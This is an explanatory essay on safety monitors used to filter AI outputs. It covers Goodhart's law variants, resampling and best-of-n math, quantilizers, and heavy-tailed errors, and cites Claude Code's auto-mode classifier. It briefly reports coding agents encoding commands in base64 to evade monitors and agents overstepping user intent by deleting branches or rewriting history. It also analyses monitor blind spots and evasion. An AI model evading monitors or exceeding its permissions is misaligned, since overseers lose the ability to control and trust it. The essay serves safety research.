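# Safety monitors used only for filtering: when selection exploits chance errors and when it rewards evasion

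## What a filtering monitor is and how a proxy can fail

A safety monitor is a program that scores an AI model's work for signs of misbehaviour. Developers can train the model to earn better scores, or they can filter its outputs, which means leaving the model unchanged and using the score only to decide which outputs go through. Defenders of filtering hold that a filter misses some bad outputs by chance but does little worse than that. The opposing intuition is that filtering is still a form of selection, and that any selection based on the score will eventually favour outputs that fool the monitor.

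Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a filtering monitor. The agent runs commands on a user's computer, some of which can do damage. In one incident, a user asked it to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches on a shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model now scores each risky command before it runs, and flagged commands do not run. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot persuade the second model to approve a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

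### Misses, false alarms and rates

The monitor in this case is a language model, but it could also be a small classifier or a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations. Monitors also differ in what they read, and more input does not always make a monitor better. The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* work for monitors of a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its actions or its activations, and monitors with access to everything the model wrote generally did best. But Anthropic's own classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands.

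A filtering monitor gives each output s a score M(s) for how clean it appears, and the output passes if M(s) is at least some threshold c. A miss is a bad output that passes, and a false alarm is a good output that the monitor flags. Raising c reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic's two-stage classifier illustrates this tradeoff. The first stage, a quick check tuned for caution, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of 52 commands that had overstepped what the user wanted. The second stage, a slower check of the commands flagged by the first, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

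Two more quantities describe the traffic. The base rate b is the share of all outputs that are bad, and the pass rate q is the share that the filter accepts. With a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f,

q = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b·m.

Suppose that one command in a thousand is bad. At Anthropic's final error rates the filter then accepts about 99.5% of all commands, and roughly five in six of those it flags are harmless. The base rate here is an assumption, and true rates may be lower still. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months and tens of millions of sessions, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. (That monitor is not a filter. As *How we monitor internal coding agents* explains, it sends serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, after the agent has acted.)

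A monitor's miss rate, m, can vary a good deal with the set of bad outputs it is measured on. The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 commands, so the true figure for such commands could easily be 10% or 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the same classifier missed 5.7%. A later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in a study with 1,053 testers. Against attacks that the firm Apollo Research designed to find the classifier's weak points, the miss rate was 12% before Anthropic hardened it and 7% afterwards, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic. Even if the monitor stays the same, m can change when the monitored model starts producing different kinds of bad output. Much of the dispute about filtering is over whether anything pushes the model towards the kinds that the monitor misses more often.

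### Four uses of one score

The simplest use of a filtering monitor is to drop flagged outputs without replacing them. A developer can also resample, drawing new outputs from the same model until one passes. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, so there is no fixed threshold and the score needed to win rises with n. These three methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but penalty training updates them. The developer runs reinforcement learning and subtracts the monitor's suspicion rating from the reward, which shifts the model towards outputs the monitor rates as clean.

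Developers keep these uses apart in practice. OpenAI, for example, monitors its reasoning models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, but aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on the chains, because the monitoring depends on their staying informative.

Auto mode doesn't quite fit this scheme. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. The agent is stopped after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The coding agents in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) work under similar rules, where the system rolls back a blocked command and returns the reason. Under these rules, the model has read why its first attempt was blocked before it makes a second, so the two attempts are not independent.

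### A threshold and four failures

The monitor's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly, in this case whether an output is harmful. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalized them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, restates the four mechanisms with a basketball example for each.

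That setting is a filter. A system has a set of possible states s. A regulator cares about a goal G(s) but can observe only a metric M(s), so the regulator picks a threshold c and admits the states with M(s) ≥ c. The coding agent's classifier fits this description, with outputs as the states and the monitor's score as the metric.

This threshold is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, the metric is the goal plus random noise, M = G + X. States with a high M tend to have both a high G and a high X, so the admitted states are predictably worse than their scores indicate. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Selecting on M still helps, because the admitted states have a higher G on average than the full set.

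The threshold is also enough to cause extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches unusual states where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The relation fitted to ordinary cases may be too simple to hold in more extreme ones, or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A monitor built from ordinary transcripts could fail in either way on very strange ones.

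Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene in the system. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball because tall people are good at it. A developer would make the same mistake by deleting suspicious words from outputs before scoring them, which raises M without changing G. A filter only admits or rejects, so it does not intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator who has the wrong causal picture but only selects gets a worse regressional or extremal effect, not a causal one.

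Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. In the basketball example, this is the aspiring professional who lies about his height. The paper divides adversarial Goodhart into two families. In the first, the agent already wants something else and takes the regulator's metric into account when it acts. In the second, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The paper names this family after the story of colonial subjects who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Penalty training fits the second family almost exactly because it includes the monitor's score in the reward. Filtering adds no such term, but it doesn't protect against an agent whose goals already differ from the regulator's and who knows about the threshold.

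### Chance error, blind spot and evasion

A monitor's errors can be random even if the monitor is deterministic. Such a monitor always gives the same output the same score, so its error on that output, M(s) − G(s), is fixed, and resubmitting the output gains nothing. The chance lies in which outputs the model happens to produce. An error counts as random here if it is unrelated to what the model is aiming at.

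A chance error is a miss unrelated to any feature that the model produces because of the monitor. For example, the monitor misses a bad command because of some accident of wording that the next bad command probably lacks.

A blind spot is a kind of bad output that the monitor systematically misses. Anthropic found one when it examined its classifier's misses. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Nobody was deliberately exploiting the blind spot; the agent was overeager, and its overeager commands often came with something that looked like approval. Resampling is a poor fix here, because if the model keeps producing the same kind of command, the monitor will keep passing it.

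Evasion is output that takes a particular form *because* that form passes the monitor, whether training produced the form or the model chose it. *How we monitor internal coding agents* lists, among other misbehaviour, agents that encoded commands in base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits, to get around monitors. Programmers also use base64 for ordinary reasons, so an encoded command alone does not show why it was encoded. *Misalignment classifiers* argues more generally that intentional misalignment is a relation between an agent and its record of actions, and cannot be identified from the record alone. For example, a model that fails a test by mistake and one that fails it on purpose may produce transcripts that look alike.

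Evasion differs from chance errors and blind spots in how the model would have behaved if a different monitor, equally accurate but with different gaps, had been in place throughout. If the model was evading the original monitor, its bad outputs would have shifted towards the new gaps. The original monitor's misses were chance errors or blind spots if the model's outputs would have stayed the same. An experimenter can run something like this comparison, at least in a small model, but a developer who sees only the outputs that passed cannot.

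An agent can evade a monitor by exploiting its blind spots. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluator measures, from a "Campbell regime", in which the agent reduces the evaluator's effective coverage by producing outputs that are harder to evaluate. Improving the evaluator helps in the Goodhart regime but may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime. The paper offers this as a conjecture, without proof.

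### Objections to the taxonomy

Some readers of Garrabrant's scheme have complained that regressional Goodhart is hardly Goodhart's law. They argue that if players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, then height is a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selects on it and remains one afterwards, with only the error that any imperfect measure has.

The complaint seems right about ordinary noise, and if anything it helps the case for filtering, because a filter that suffers only from this effect is barely affected by Goodhart's law. But noise can also include very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the effect of selecting above a threshold depends on how often such errors occur. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selection stays useful. As large errors become relatively more common, stricter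 selection first becomes useless and can then do harm, even though the model includes no adversary.

A second complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad, because it covers both a badly designed incentive and an agent that corrupts the information its overseer receives. David Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said in their paper that this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He added that, in his later analysis, every failure with several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He and Garrabrant made a similar point in the paper, that other agents can produce any of the earlier effects.

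If Manheim is right, adversarial Goodhart has no statistical signature of its own, and "adversarial" describes how a failure came about. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the taxonomy as separating benign drift in a proxy from optimization that seeks out the gap between the proxy and its target. It also reads this literature as agreeing that the gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. That fairly describes where the gaps are, but how often outputs land in them also depends on the model, and intent, or training that has the same effect, can change that frequency a great deal.

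### The thesis

Matt MacDermott's 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* is probably the clearest statement of the case for filtering. The essay is about testing whole trained models, but its argument also applies to single outputs. In its example, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each tests for this with one sentence to translate. Alice asks people in the street to translate it, and the first to succeed really does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to walk past looks up the translation and takes the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else in the street.

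Alice resamples until an output passes, and Bob trains the model with penalties. MacDermott's claim about resampling follows from the definition of conditional probability. Resampling draws fairly from the model's passing outputs, so an accepted output has the same chance of being good as a random passing output from that model. His claim about penalties is, as he says, a judgement about how training tends to go.

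For monitors, the thesis is that filtering exposes a developer to the monitor's chance errors and existing blind spots but does not by itself produce evasion. The calculation assumes that the passers-by have not seen a poster. It remains unclear how far a developer can tighten the filter, or reuse what it lets through, before the model's outputs begin to reflect the test, and whether a model can find out about the test in some other way.

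## What one pass of filtering does to a fixed model's outputs

MacDermott's claim about resampling follows from a short calculation. Let P(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and let a(x) be the chance that the monitor accepts x. With a deterministic monitor a(x) is either 0 or 1, and with a noisy one it can lie anywhere in between. The chance that the model produces x and the monitor then accepts it is P(x)·a(x), and the pass rate q is the sum of these products over all outputs. Among the outputs that pass, x therefore has probability

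P(x | pass) = P(x)·a(x) / q.

Since a(x) is at most 1, this is at most P(x)/q, so filtering can make an output at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. The proof doesn't depend on why x passes, so the bound holds whether x was designed to evade the monitor or passes by luck. It also holds for the total probability of any set of outputs, such as all the evasive ones. An output that the model would never have produced still has probability zero after filtering.

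*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies the same formula for strict pass/fail rules, such as a rule that a text must contain a given string. It shows that, of all distributions whose outputs always pass, the filtered distribution is the closest to the original model's. Distance here is KL divergence, which measures in nats how far selection or training has moved a distribution of outputs from the original one. If a fixed rule accepts a fraction q of outputs, the distance is −ln q, so a filter that accepts 90% of outputs moves the distribution by about 0.1 nats.

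### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Then 100 bad outputs and 8,910 good ones pass, for a pass rate of 0.901. The share of bad outputs falls from 10% to 1.1%. Since 1/0.901 is about 1.11, no output becomes more than 1.11 times as likely as it was before filtering.

That last figure doesn't depend on the monitor being any good, because a filter that accepts most outputs cannot raise the share of bad ones much, whatever errors it makes. If a monitor also accepted 9,010 of the 10,000 outputs but flagged only good ones, all 1,000 bad outputs would pass. They would make up 11.1% of the accepted outputs, up from 10% before filtering.

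The main argument for filtering is that it can only change the proportions of what the model already produces, and when most outputs pass, it can't make any kind of output much more common. If 90% of outputs pass and one output in 100,000 hides a command from the monitor by encoding it, then at most 1.11 in 100,000 accepted outputs will do so.

A developer who reads only the misses will see a higher proportion of evasive outputs than the model produced among its bad outputs. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 bad outputs are evasive and that all 10 pass. They make up 1% of the bad outputs but 10% of the 100 misses. Their share rose because the filter removed most of the other bad outputs. The model wrote the same 10 evasive outputs it would have written without a filter, so the increase doesn't show that filtering made the model more evasive. Among bad outputs, the pass rate is the miss rate m,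 so the bound on this increase is a factor of 1/m, or 10. The change in proportions could still matter if the developer later trains on the outputs that passed.

The bound is also relative to P, and P may already contain a lot of evasion. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of one kind of adversarial Goodhart, the agent selects first, knowing which metric the regulator will use, and the regulator selects second. In the formula above, the agent's selection is already part of P before filtering. Evasion can therefore be common in the filtered outputs even if filtering raises its probability by a factor of at most 1.11.

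### Quantilizers

The same bound appears in Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), which proposes a way to limit how hard an AI system optimizes. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility may find a harmful action that its utility function happens to rate highly. A q-quantilizer instead ranks actions from a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might, for example, weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. According to MIRI's summary of the result, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

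The proof is the one above with a cost attached to each output. If c(x) is any cost that is never negative, then

E[c | pass] = Σ P(x)·a(x)·c(x) / q ≤ E[c] / q.

This holds for every such cost at once, including harms that nobody thought to measure. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. A filtering monitor whose threshold admits the top 90% of a model's outputs is a 0.9-quantilizer, with the monitor's score as the utility and the model as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer.

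A quantilizer fixes q in advance, but in practice a developer usually fixes the threshold, so q falls and the bound loosens whenever the traffic gets more suspicious. The base distribution is also different. A guarantee of being at most 1.11 times as harmful as a typical human would be quite reassuring, but a filter's bound is relative to the unfiltered model, so it is reassuring only if that model was tolerable to begin with.

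MIRI's summary adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For a filter, the bound weakens over a long task because the per-step factors multiply. If 99.5% of candidate commands pass at every step, a particular sequence of 100 commands can become at most 1.65 times as likely. At a pass rate of 90.1% per step, the limit is about 34,000 times, which is too high to be much of a constraint. Most sequences will stay far below the limit because only a sequence whose every step is sure to pass gets the full factor, but a careful multi-step evasion would be such a sequence.

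### Where the misses fall

The 100 misses in the example could arise in very different ways. One monitor might give every bad output the same 10% chance of passing. Another might catch every bad output except those of one kind, which makes up 10% of bad outputs. The miss rate, the pass rate, the 1.1% and the 1.11 are the same for both monitors.

The two monitors perform differently when the model's tasks change or the developer adds another monitor. Suppose that users start giving the model different tasks, so that the second monitor's blind spot accounts for 200 of the 1,000 bad outputs. The second monitor then misses 200, while the first still misses 100. Or suppose that the tasks stay the same and the developer adds another monitor with the same error rates. Adding it to the first monitor cuts the misses from 100 to 10 if their errors are independent, but adding it to the second leaves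 all 100 if they share the same blind spot.

Real monitors seem to fall between the two, and often closer to the second than a developer would like. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at how eight language-model judges rated 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the 15% or so expected if the judges had erred independently. Nobody had trained the answers against these judges, but some wrong answers are plausible and fool most judges for the same reasons.

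The miss rate also changes when the developer changes models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar used the original tests as the monitor and a more thorough set as the ground truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so basic tests catch fewer of them. The effect may be easier to fix for monitors that give a score. Under 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the smaller one. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A rise in misses after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence of evasion.

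### Dropping and resampling

The calculation so far assumes the developer drops every output the monitor flags. It also holds for resampling if every prompt is the same or if each new draw uses a new prompt. Usually, though, prompts differ, and a developer who resamples has the model try the same prompt again.

This example uses the same monitor error rates as before and 10,000 prompts. On 9,000 ordinary prompts, 1% of the model's outputs are bad. On the other 1,000, the hard prompts, every output is bad. Without a filter, 1,090 of the 10,000 outputs (10.9%) would be bad.

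The ordinary prompts yield 90 bad outputs, of which 9 pass, and 8,910 good ones, of which about 8,821 pass. The hard prompts yield 1,000 bad outputs, of which 100 pass. Dropping the outputs that fail leaves about 8,930, of which 109, or 1.2%, are bad.

With unlimited resampling, every prompt eventually gets an output that passes. On an ordinary prompt, the probability that an output is bad and passes is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the probability that it is good and passes is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. About 0.1% of accepted outputs are therefore bad, or about 9 over the 9,000 ordinary prompts. On a hard prompt, every output is bad, so the model resamples until a bad one passes, and all 1,000 hard prompts end with a bad output. The total is about 1,009 bad outputs out of 10,000, or 10.1%, which means resampling has undone nearly all of the filter's benefit.

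The difference arises because dropping removes 90% of the hard prompts from the traffic, while resampling keeps all of them and redraws each one until an output passes. This involves no strategy, since the model does the same thing on every draw and learns nothing from a rejection. The monitor's error rates also never change.

The 1/q bound still holds under resampling, but it applies to each prompt separately, with q equal to that prompt's pass rate. On ordinary prompts the pass rate is 98% and the bound is 1.02. On hard prompts the pass rate is 10%, so a bad output can become up to ten times as likely, and in this example the bad outputs that pass do become ten times as likely. A developer who resamples would be wrong to quote the limit of 1.12 implied by the average pass rate over all prompts, which is about 89%. MacDermott's argument needs the same qualification, since resampling draws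 fairly from the passing outputs to a given prompt, which may not include any good ones.

Dropping has its own cost, since the user gets nothing when the monitor flags a good output. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, filtering an agent's patches through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. This is the ordinary reason for wanting to retry. (Best-of-n also delivers something for every prompt, and Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, find that it converges to the same accuracy as resampling as compute grows without limit.)

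### Limits on retries

A developer can compromise by allowing up to N draws per prompt and delivering nothing if none of them passes. Iyengar derives the exact formula. If a draw passes with probability s, and is both good and passes with probability g, then the chance of delivering a good output is

(g/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes within N draws, and it rises with N. The first is the share of passing outputs that are good, and more draws don't change it. On hard prompts g is zero, so extra draws only add bad outputs. For the 10,000 prompts above, the formula gives these results:

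| Draws allowed | Good outputs delivered | Bad outputs delivered | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dropping) | 8,821 | 109 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8,988 | 199 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 8,991 | 280 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 8,991 | 660 | 6.8% |
| No limit | 8,991 | 1,009 | 10.1% |

The first retry recovers 167 good outputs but adds 90 bad ones. The second recovers 3 and adds 81. If the harm from a bad output is more than about twice the benefit of a good one, even the first retry does more harm than good here. Retries add so many bad outputs because a flag is evidence about the prompt as well as the output. Of the 1,070 outputs that the monitor flags on the first draw, 900 come from hard prompts, so a flagged prompt is hard with probability 84%. After a second flag in a row, the probability is above 99%.

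My example is deliberately extreme, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from several models, accepted the first that passed the basic tests, and checked it against more thorough ones. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8, and finding nothing scored 0. The rate of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. The rise occurred because the tasks fell into two groups, even though attempts at any one task are independent. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted, even with no penalty for compute.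 With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was zero.

The size of the effect varies. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts, but it rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The hard prompts in my example are an extreme case, because none of the model's outputs on them are good. If even 5% were good, about a third of the outputs that eventually passed would be good.

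In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in maths solutions that developers might use as training data. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get a mix of passing and failing solutions, then asked human experts to recheck a sample of the passing ones. The experts judged 28% of these wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Rechecks by two language models showed the same trend, but with error rates roughly half the experts' figures for one model and a quarter for the other.

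A problem that has needed many attempts is probably one the model rarely gets right, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be a mistake. The proof by Rao and colleagues relies on this fact and involves no adversary and no change in the verifier's error rate. They describe this kind of search as an "adversarial miner" of the reward function, but "adversarial" is the wrong word in the terminology used here. Either description supports the same practical advice, to keep the number of attempts small. The distinction matters to the dispute about filtering because a rising error rate under resampling looks a lot like a model learning to beat its monitor, but can arise without any learning.

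These calculations assume that each draw is independent of earlier rejections, so they don't cover agents like Claude Code that read the reason for a block.

### Noisy verdicts and fixed verdicts

In the example, each new draw on a hard prompt had an independent 10% chance of passing. The monitor may be noisy, meaning its error varies randomly from query to query, so it may pass an output that it previously flagged. Or the monitor may be deterministic while the model writes a different bad output each time, one in ten of which the monitor misses. The resampling calculation is the same in both cases.

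It comes out differently if the model repeats itself. Suppose that for each hard prompt the model writes one particular bad output, every time. A noisy monitor still lets it through eventually, after ten queries on average. A deterministic monitor accepts it at once on 100 of the 1,000 hard prompts and never accepts it on the other 900. Resampling then delivers 109 bad outputs among 9,100, or 1.2%, the same rate as dropping. (The developer still needs a limit on retries, or the system will run forever on those 900 prompts.)

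So a noisy monitor is worse than a deterministic one with the same miss rate if the model tends to repeat itself and the system keeps resampling. Storing the first verdict and reusing it removes this weakness for exact repeats, but an output with a changed variable name still gets a new verdict.

Noise also has an advantage because a developer can average it out. If a noisy monitor passes each bad output with probability 10%, independently on each query, then taking the majority of three verdicts lowers that probability to 2.8%. A deterministic monitor gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the query doesn't reduce its errors.

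Most monitors made from language models behave in a mixed way, which Iyengar represents by giving each output its own chance of passing a single query. Majority voting pushes that chance towards 0 or 1. A bad output that passes 10% of queries becomes less likely to pass, but one that passes 70% becomes more likely to. Whether voting helps depends on how many bad outputs are of each kind and on how voting changes the acceptance of good outputs. If it multiplies the acceptance rate of bad outputs by a larger factor than that of good ones, the share of good outputs among those that pass falls.

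Both outcomes occur in Iyengar's data, where each query went to one of the eight judges at random. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine queries instead of using one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Voting lowered the best achievable share of correct answers on 61% of the problems, and the average barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting over nine queries cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the best achievable share of correct answers on 86% of the questions.

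Two easy measurements can show a developer which situation applies. Sending the monitor the same bad output many times shows how much of the error is noise that voting could remove. Sending it many different bad outputs for the same prompt shows how often a retry gets past the monitor because the model has varied its output. An overall miss rate, such as the 10% in the example, combines both kinds of error.

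## What happens as selection gets stricter

A pass/fail filter cannot raise an output's probability past the 1/q bound, however often the developer resamples. A graded score removes that limit because the developer can keep raising the threshold or, in best-of-n, keep adding draws. The selected outputs then come from further out in the tail of the model's distribution, where the monitor probably had few training examples.

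### Measuring selection strength

KL divergence from the model's original output distribution roughly measures how strict a selection is. For a threshold that a fraction q of outputs pass, it is ln(1/q) nats. For best-of-n, if no two outputs tie, it can be calculated from each output's score percentile u, which runs from 0 to 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected outputs, which is ln n − (n−1)/n nats. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely.

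| Selection | Strength (nats) | Largest increase in any output's probability | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept top 90% | 0.11 | 1.11 times | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Accept top 50% | 0.69 | 2 times | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Accept top 1% | 4.6 | 100 times | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 4 times | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 16 times | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 times | 4.58 | 2.29 |

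The last two columns assume that the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variance 1. They also show that nats are an imperfect measure, since best-of-4 gains more quality than accepting the top half while using slightly fewer nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns against comparing different optimization methods by KL divergence. Some changes to a model add nats without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very few nats. The measure works better for comparing stricter and looser versions of the same method.

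### Ordinary noise

As before, let the score be M = G + X, where G is true quality and X is independent noise. If both are normal, the expected quality of an output with score m is

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[X]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

When quality and noise contribute equal variance to the score, half of an output's score advantage reflects higher quality. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and noise each have variance 1, the score's standard deviation is √2, so best-of-16 raises the score by about 2.5, of which 1.25 is a real gain in quality. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain would be real.

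With normal noise, regressional Goodhart shrinks the gain from stricter selection but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normal noise and show that it holds approximately for any noise confined to a narrow enough range. So if quality starts to fall as selection gets stricter, something other than this kind of noise must be the cause.

### Quality that rises and then falls

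Gao and colleagues looked for such a fall in models of the GPT-3 generation. They studied reward models, which score a response by how much people would like it. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then ran best-of-n using a proxy's scores and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

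The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

R = d(α − βd)

fitted the gold score well, where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because KL divergence is d², a developer who selects with four times as many nats as the best amount loses the whole gain.

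One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy's favourite was "A sponge". With 100 draws it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and cut the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. (The trend is much cleaner over many questions than on any one of them. With 30,000 draws, the winner for this riddle was an answer about potholes that the gold model rated above the sponge.)

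Gao and colleagues interpret the two parts of the curve using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and the linear part of the gold score rises less steeply. They attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart, because noise takes a constant share of each gain. Such noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the later decline, the β term, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this reading, but the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

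Gao and colleagues do not expect their data to include adversarial effects, because they thought the models too weak to manipulate a proxy, and they warn that the curves may break down for models that can. There is a stronger reason not to expect these effects in best-of-n. The model that wrote the responses had trained on human demonstrations and never received the proxy's scores, so it could not adapt to them. The decline in gold score came entirely from selecting among outputs that the model would have produced anyway. Using a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion did not speed up the decline either, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

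### Rare but very large errors

An example shows how selection alone can produce such a decline. Suppose output quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a monitor scores it perfectly, except that it gives the top mark to one output in a thousand, chosen at random. Accepting the top 90% of outputs gives an average quality of 0.20, and accepting the top 10% gives 1.74. At the top 1% the average is 2.43, although a tenth of the accepted outputs are now errors. At the top 0.1% only the errors remain, so the average is 0, the same as with no filter.

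A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to a filter that accepts outputs whose score, the sum of quality and error, is above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and very high quality is much rarer than very large errors, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to that of the unfiltered model as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit.

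El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study whether score and quality remain correlated among the accepted outputs as selection gets stricter. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero very slowly and quality keeps improving. If quality has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches zero and quality levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. But if the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative, and average quality rises and then drops sharply.

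The negative correlation arises even though the error in this model does not depend on quality. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same threshold, and under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. Among the accepted outputs, the worst ones therefore tend to have the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality before selection, accepting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies when errors are thick-tailed and the goal has an upper limit. When quality also follows a power law, selection can get much stricter before it becomes counterproductive. In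 one of their examples, this happened only around the top one in four million.

We don't know how heavy the tails of real scores are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is some evidence of light tails, but 16,000 texts are too few to show much about errors that occur once in a million outputs. The tests also measured the scores, not the errors in them.

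### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, so that the features which earn an undeserved score also tend to make a response worse. (They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

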